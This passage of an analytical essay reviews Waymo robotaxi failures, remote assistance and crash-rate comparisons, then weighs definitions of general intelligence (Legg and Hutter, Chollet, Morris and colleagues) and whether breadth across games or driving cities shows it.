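On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, according to AutoSpies. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward although the order to wait still applied, and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its fleet for such situations on 6 November.

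### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars can ask a person for help, and the company's staff do several kinds of work. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. More often, remote workers only interpret a scene for the car.

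Remote staff can misinterpret a scene. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport-accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

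Remote help can also run out when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked streets (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

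Waymo wrote in a blog post a few days later that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With lights out across the city, there were so many requests that staff answered late, and the cars waited where they were. The company said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

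A queue of requests for help can build up quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, about eight workers are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every two minutes, the fleet needs 250 workers. A company staffed for an ordinary day will have far too few, and cars will be stuck waiting even if every one of them would have made the right decision alone.

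There is much less data on how often driverless cars request human help than on how often they crash. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. That figure is old and comes from a different system, so it is weak evidence about Waymo's cars today. Waymo's remedy for the freeway construction fault in June also allowed more remote assistance when a car enters a construction zone.

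Human help matters for any claim about breadth. If a car handles a strange junction because somebody in Michigan identified what was in front of it, its success depends on both the software and that person, just as a game-playing agent's success depends partly on any ready-made commands it uses. A company could expand into a difficult city by improving its software or by answering more of its cars' requests for help, and a count of cities wouldn't distinguish the two. The number of requests per mile, broken down by type of situation, would be a much better measure of what the software can do alone.

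Mass stoppages can have causes other than a shortage of human helpers. At least a hundred of Baidu's self-driving taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). When many cars depend on the same software and support, one fault can stop them all, whereas human drivers rarely all stop at once.

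### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record is strong. Its data from 170 million driverless miles indicate that it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). That is about 92% fewer crashes. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to HeadTopics.

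Such numbers depend on which human driving they are compared with. City streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and robotaxis do much of their driving in cities. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles in the centre of a county and two in its suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the county's average is 2.5. But a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving there should be compared with

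0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 crashes per million miles

Using the county's average would make the fleet look worse than it is. A comparison with the whole country could be even less accurate, because it would include freeways, which have few crashes per mile.

The most careful published comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), which covers Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers adjusted for where the cars drove by leaving out freeways and weighting the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drove most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so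 outsiders can check much of the data.

Differences this large are unlikely to come from a flaw in the matching, so they are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Tesla's safety claims have less support. In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claims "weak and misleading".

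But a crash rate within a chosen domain doesn't measure how wide that domain is. When Waymo suspends its taxis before a storm, people keep driving, and their crashes in the storm can still count in the human figures. A person who drives only on dry days may have an excellent record without being able to drive in snow. A crash rate also leaves out errors that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. Waymo's decision to keep its cars off flooded streets is sensible, but it leaves little evidence of how well they would cope there.

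### Tests built from rare scenes

Researchers can collect recordings of unusual events instead of driving millions of miles to encounter them. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset for end-to-end driving, contains 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. A model receives pictures from eight cameras, a route instruction and the car's recent movements, and must plan the next five seconds of driving.

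Scoring a planned path by its distance from the human driver's path works badly in unusual situations. If a fallen branch blocks half the lane, steering around it and stopping may both be reasonable, but a plan halfway between them would hit the branch. Waymo therefore had people rate several possible paths for each scene on a scale from 0 to 10. A model's plan scores well if it stays close to a highly rated path, even if the human driver did something else.

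This measures judgement in rare scenes far more directly than average error over ordinary traffic, and it lets researchers compare systems on exactly the same events. But the test is open-loop, so a system's mistakes don't affect what happens next. Five seconds is also too short to test whether a car would keep obeying an officer it could no longer see, or whether it would turn back after finding the next street flooded too. Waymo could include only the kinds of event its cars had already recorded.

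## Whether breadth in games and driving is evidence of general intelligence

A system that handled every rare scene Waymo has recorded would still only be able to drive, and a network that plays a thousand games may be unable to do anything else. Yet people often take both kinds of success as signs of general intelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on what the term means, and researchers have defined it in quite different ways.

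### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They take "wide range" to include every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up an agent's results in all of them:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For instance, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers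 and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose there are only two environments. One is a button game that pays whenever the player presses a different button from last time, and it takes 3 bits to describe. The other is chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A chess program meets a simple learner that keeps statistics on which moves paid off after which:

| Environment | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
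|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The learner scores about a hundred times as much as a perfect chess program. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learner for the same reason. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

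On this definition, a computer game that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), so even thousands of such games would add practically nothing to the total. Breadth in games therefore matters mainly as a sign that the agent would also learn in simpler settings. A frozen network's ability to play 41 Atari games is weak evidence of that. DQN's results are somewhat stronger evidence if we treat DQN as a method that learns from scratch in each new environment.

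Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to describe the environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score especially high.

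Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is not a measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution to the test differs from the simplest one that would have worked in training. Suppose a person and a network both reach a skill of 1 at a game with a difficulty of 0.6. If the person's priors come to 0.2 and experience to 0.1, the person scores 0.6/0.3,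 or 2. If the network started with nothing and needed experience worth 3, it scores 0.2.

Chollet also asks whether the test is new to the developers as well as to the system. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution into a program, the program has not been tested on the puzzle before, but the engineer did all the thinking. Chollet therefore calculates difficulty relative to everything the developers built in. If they built in the whole answer, the difficulty and the score are both zero.

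He describes several levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise. Local generalisation means coping with new cases of a familiar task, such as fresh levels from the same generator. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain, including situations the developers didn't foresee. His examples are a Level 5 self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, had achieved this.

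*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, an elderly judge who learns slowly but decides wisely also seems intelligent.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat performance and generality as separate scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" on their scale if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is "Virtuoso" but narrow. A system might be competent at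 80 tasks out of 100 and expert at 20, so how general it is depends on the standard chosen.

Their "general" column requires a system to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). A system that played every game on a console would probably still count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the division into narrow and general and propose five degrees of generality instead. Degrees seem better suited to an agent such as SIMA 2, which plays many games but is much worse than people at most mental work.

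### The argument from breadth

The case for treating breadth as evidence of general intelligence needs three premises:

1. The system does well on many varied tasks.
2. Those tasks are a fair sample of what general intelligence is for.
3. Neither its designers' preparation nor training data that covered the tests explains its success.

If all three hold, the system is generally intelligent to that degree, even if it doesn't succeed at everything.

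We often infer general ability from a person's skill at one task, and the inference is usually right. Nobody is born able to play chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn much else. Chollet points out that this doesn't follow for a machine that became good some other way. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 largely by brute-force search. Many people had assumed that a champion machine would need the abilities that the psychologist Allen Newell listed in 1973 as part of chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge of how to build it was much use beyond similar board games.

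### How varied and how representative the tasks are

The number of tasks is a poor guide to their variety. If fifty games all require aiming, dodging and navigating, a system with only those three skills could do well in all of them. Script2Play's transfer results are consistent with this, since its versions without combat practice scored zero in the shooting game. Wayve's 500 cities likewise all test driving.

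Driving is still a demanding domain, because roads produce situations that nobody anticipated. A car that could cope unaided with floods, hand signals and dead traffic lights everywhere would show broad generalisation in Chollet's sense. No car has done this yet, and doing it would be little evidence of ability outside driving.

Games sample human abilities more widely. Ying and colleagues argue that people invent games partly to prepare for life, so all possible human games together exercise most of the skills life requires, from planning to understanding other people. They contrast these games with a universal set of tasks like Legg and Hutter's, most of which nobody would want to build or play.

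Games have to be enjoyable, which limits the situations they contain. Players abandon games that are tedious, unfair or unclear about what counts as success, but much of ordinary life is all three. Raising a child, for example, has no score and cannot be restarted. Benchmarks narrow the sample further. Ying and colleagues excluded games that need extensive specialised knowledge, such as poker, and games without a measurable score, and they acknowledge that their collection covers only casual digital games. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

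The fact that games suit human senses and interests is less of a problem. Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, struggle with three and are effectively helpless with four. He compares this to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb mountains and play basketball but couldn't survive unaided in most of the universe.

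If "general" means general across the things people do, tests made for people are the right ones, but we still need to ask how much of what people do they cover. Legg and Hutter would reject this human standard, but human-like generality is easier to test than generality by their own measure, which is hard to apply even to a human.

### Whether preparation explains the success

Chollet's example of skill without much intelligence is a program that uses a lookup table. The developer stores a huge number of game situations with a good action for each, and the program responds to a new situation by finding the most similar one in the table and taking the action stored with it. With enough entries, the program could play any video game, but it would fail in any situation that wasn't close to one in the table.

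The number of entries needed depends on the task. If ten features describe a situation and each has ten possible values, full coverage takes 10 billion entries, and with twelve features it takes a trillion. A simple game may need few features, but driving involves many more, including weather, faded road paint and pedestrians' body language. Chollet cites a driving project in which 30 million examples were not enough for a network to learn to drive by plain imitation.

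Neural networks are more than lookup tables, but heavy training can hide similar weaknesses in them. After 45,000 years' worth of play, OpenAI Five beat top players at a version of the battle game *Dota 2* restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days strategies that reliably beat it.

Hidden tests don't fully prevent this, since a developer can train a model on similar tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do so for the earlier ARC puzzles. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solves them and checks its answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After the model has worked through millions of puzzles this way, the hidden ones may contain little that is new to it.

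How strongly a good result suggests that a system is a flexible learner depends on how much more likely a flexible learner is to achieve it than a system that merely covered the games in training. Suppose both would pass a set of published games 90% of the time. A pass is then no evidence either way. If the games are hidden and of unfamiliar kinds, the flexible learner might still pass 90% of the time, but the other system only 10%. A pass would then multiply the odds that the system is a flexible learner by nine.

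GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games is much better evidence of general intelligence than a high score on Atari, because the system can't have memorised those exact games. But outsiders don't know how many similar games it had practised, so they can't say how much weight to give the score. Chollet proposes that an independent examiner invent variants of a game the system has learned, with rules different enough that the old strategy no longer works, and measure how much practice the system needs on each. By comparison, a strong human *Dota 2* player can often play a brand new character well on the first try.

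Defenders of the argument from breadth can reply that human breadth may come from coverage too. Children spend years on games and facts they can't use at the time, and Chollet says this prepares them for situations they haven't met. Like Lake and colleagues, he also traces people's quick learning to inborn assumptions. Legg and Hutter go further and say they would call even a machine that used an absurdly large look-up table intelligent, provided it really succeeded in a wide range of environments.

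ARC Prize argues in its technical report that models reason well only in domains they have enough knowledge of, while human reasoning has no such limit. That seems too strong, because people in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues became much slower at a game when its graphics did not match their usual assumptions.

The reply rebuts the view that training on similar cases disqualifies a system from being intelligent. It doesn't show that all coverage is equally good evidence of intelligence, because systems with the same training can differ in how far their abilities extend beyond it and how much practice they need on new tasks.

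### A genre nobody had invented

Suppose a system is trained on every computer game released before anyone thought of rhythm games, in which the player presses buttons in time with music. It learns to play each game as well as a good human player, and then somebody invents the first rhythm game.

A system that has learned many games might play one from a newly invented genre well at once, pick it up in an hour as a person would, or need a thousand hours of practice. Its record on the old games would be the same in all three cases, so that record alone can't distinguish them. A system that needs a thousand hours has many skills but learns poorly, while one that needs an hour has what Chollet is looking for. Instant success is harder to interpret, because the system may have generalised very well, or the new genre may resemble older games more than its inventor thought, since they also require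 well-timed button presses.

People would come to the game having already clapped along to songs and danced at weddings, so a system that has never processed music would be at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it learns. In a fair test, the system would get recordings of music beforehand, but not recordings of anyone playing the game.

Researchers could run something close to this by removing every rhythm game from a training set, along with videos and written descriptions of them. They would have to do the same with other genres, because one success could be luck. In Legg and Hutter's measure, each new genre is one more environment, and failing at it would barely change the total. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, and a system that needed a thousand hours to learn a new genre could lack that ability while still ranking high on performance in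 existing games.

### What failures show

The opposite argument is that neither Astra nor Waymo's system is general, because Astra loses most fast games that don't pause and Waymo takes its cars off the road when storms are coming. This argument also needs the premises that a generally intelligent system must succeed at these tasks and that the failures come from a lack of intelligence rather than slow hardware, poor vision or the wrong body.

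Psychologists have long dealt with the problem that a test's format can hide ability. David Wechsler added non-verbal tasks to intelligence tests because he thought the earlier, mostly verbal tests underrated people who were deaf or didn't speak the language well. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a purely visual test could underestimate their ability to learn.

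To find the cause of a failure, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Astra did far better when the minigames ran in slow motion, so speed caused much of its trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it had trouble reading the grid, although the harness also differed. When snow stuck to a lidar sensor blocks its view, cleaning it off would show how well the car can drive on a snow-covered road.

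The failures that remain are better evidence against generality. The Waymo car in San Antonio had detected water that might be too deep and drove on anyway. Astra still failed some of the minigames even when they paused to wait for it. How a system responds to failure also matters. A system that slides on its first icy corner and takes the next one slowly has shown more general ability than one that repeats the mistake until engineers update it.

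None of the three definitions requires quick reactions. Legg and Hutter's agent takes turns with its environment, with no time limit on its thinking. Chollet mentions speed, energy use and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include, and Morris and colleagues treat physical ability as adding to generality without being necessary for it, according to *Defining AI Agents*. Someone who thinks that knowing when to stop deliberating is part of intelligence can fairly object to this omission.

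People who make these arguments also tend to confuse what one person can do with what humanity as a whole can do. "People can drive in snow" is true of humanity, but a lifelong resident of Phoenix may never have tried. If skills at ten games were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median at all ten. The skills are related, so more people would manage it, but hardly anyone is good at everything. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single well-educated adult as its standard across ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Morris and colleagues use percentiles that may compare a system with different skilled people on each task, which is a harder standard to meet.

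Chollet notes that people become more general by pooling their efforts and using tools. Expecting one system to match the best human at every task therefore means comparing it with a civilisation rather than one person. Likewise, the performance of four Minecraft agents that share notes, or of a fleet of taxis with remote staff, is that of a group.

### The driver who can't sail

Imagine a woman who can drive superbly in any city, in any weather and on either side of the road. She takes up sailing. A boat can't sail straight into the wind, so she has to learn to zigzag upwind, and after ten years of lessons she still can't do it.

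Someone who can drive in many cities might fail to learn to sail for several reasons. If she is too seasick to concentrate, or understands how to zigzag into the wind but her hands are too weak for the ropes, her failure has little to do with intelligence. If she can't grasp how to use the wind but has learned to cook, keep accounts and speak Portuguese in the meantime, we would still call her generally intelligent, because most people have gaps like that. But if she has learned nothing new since she learned to drive, the number of cities shows only how extensive her driving skill is. It doesn't show whether she could acquire another skill.

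Unlike her, a driving network has no input for the wind and no way to move a sail. Developers could add both and train it further. If it then learned to sail with much less practice than an untrained network, that would show that some of what it had learned on roads was general. No driving company has published such a test, even for a task closer to driving, such as steering a motorboat.

It also matters whether the system or its developers do the learning. Chollet argues that a trained program has skill, while the intelligence lies in the process that produced it. A car whose weights stay fixed on the road is mostly a trained program. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, the company's engineers diagnosed the fault and changed the software. If Waymo taught its network to sail, much of the credit for generality would belong to the engineers and their training methods. An agent that keeps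 its own notes and plays *Earthborne Rangers* better after eight practice games deserves more of the credit, although people still supply its harness.
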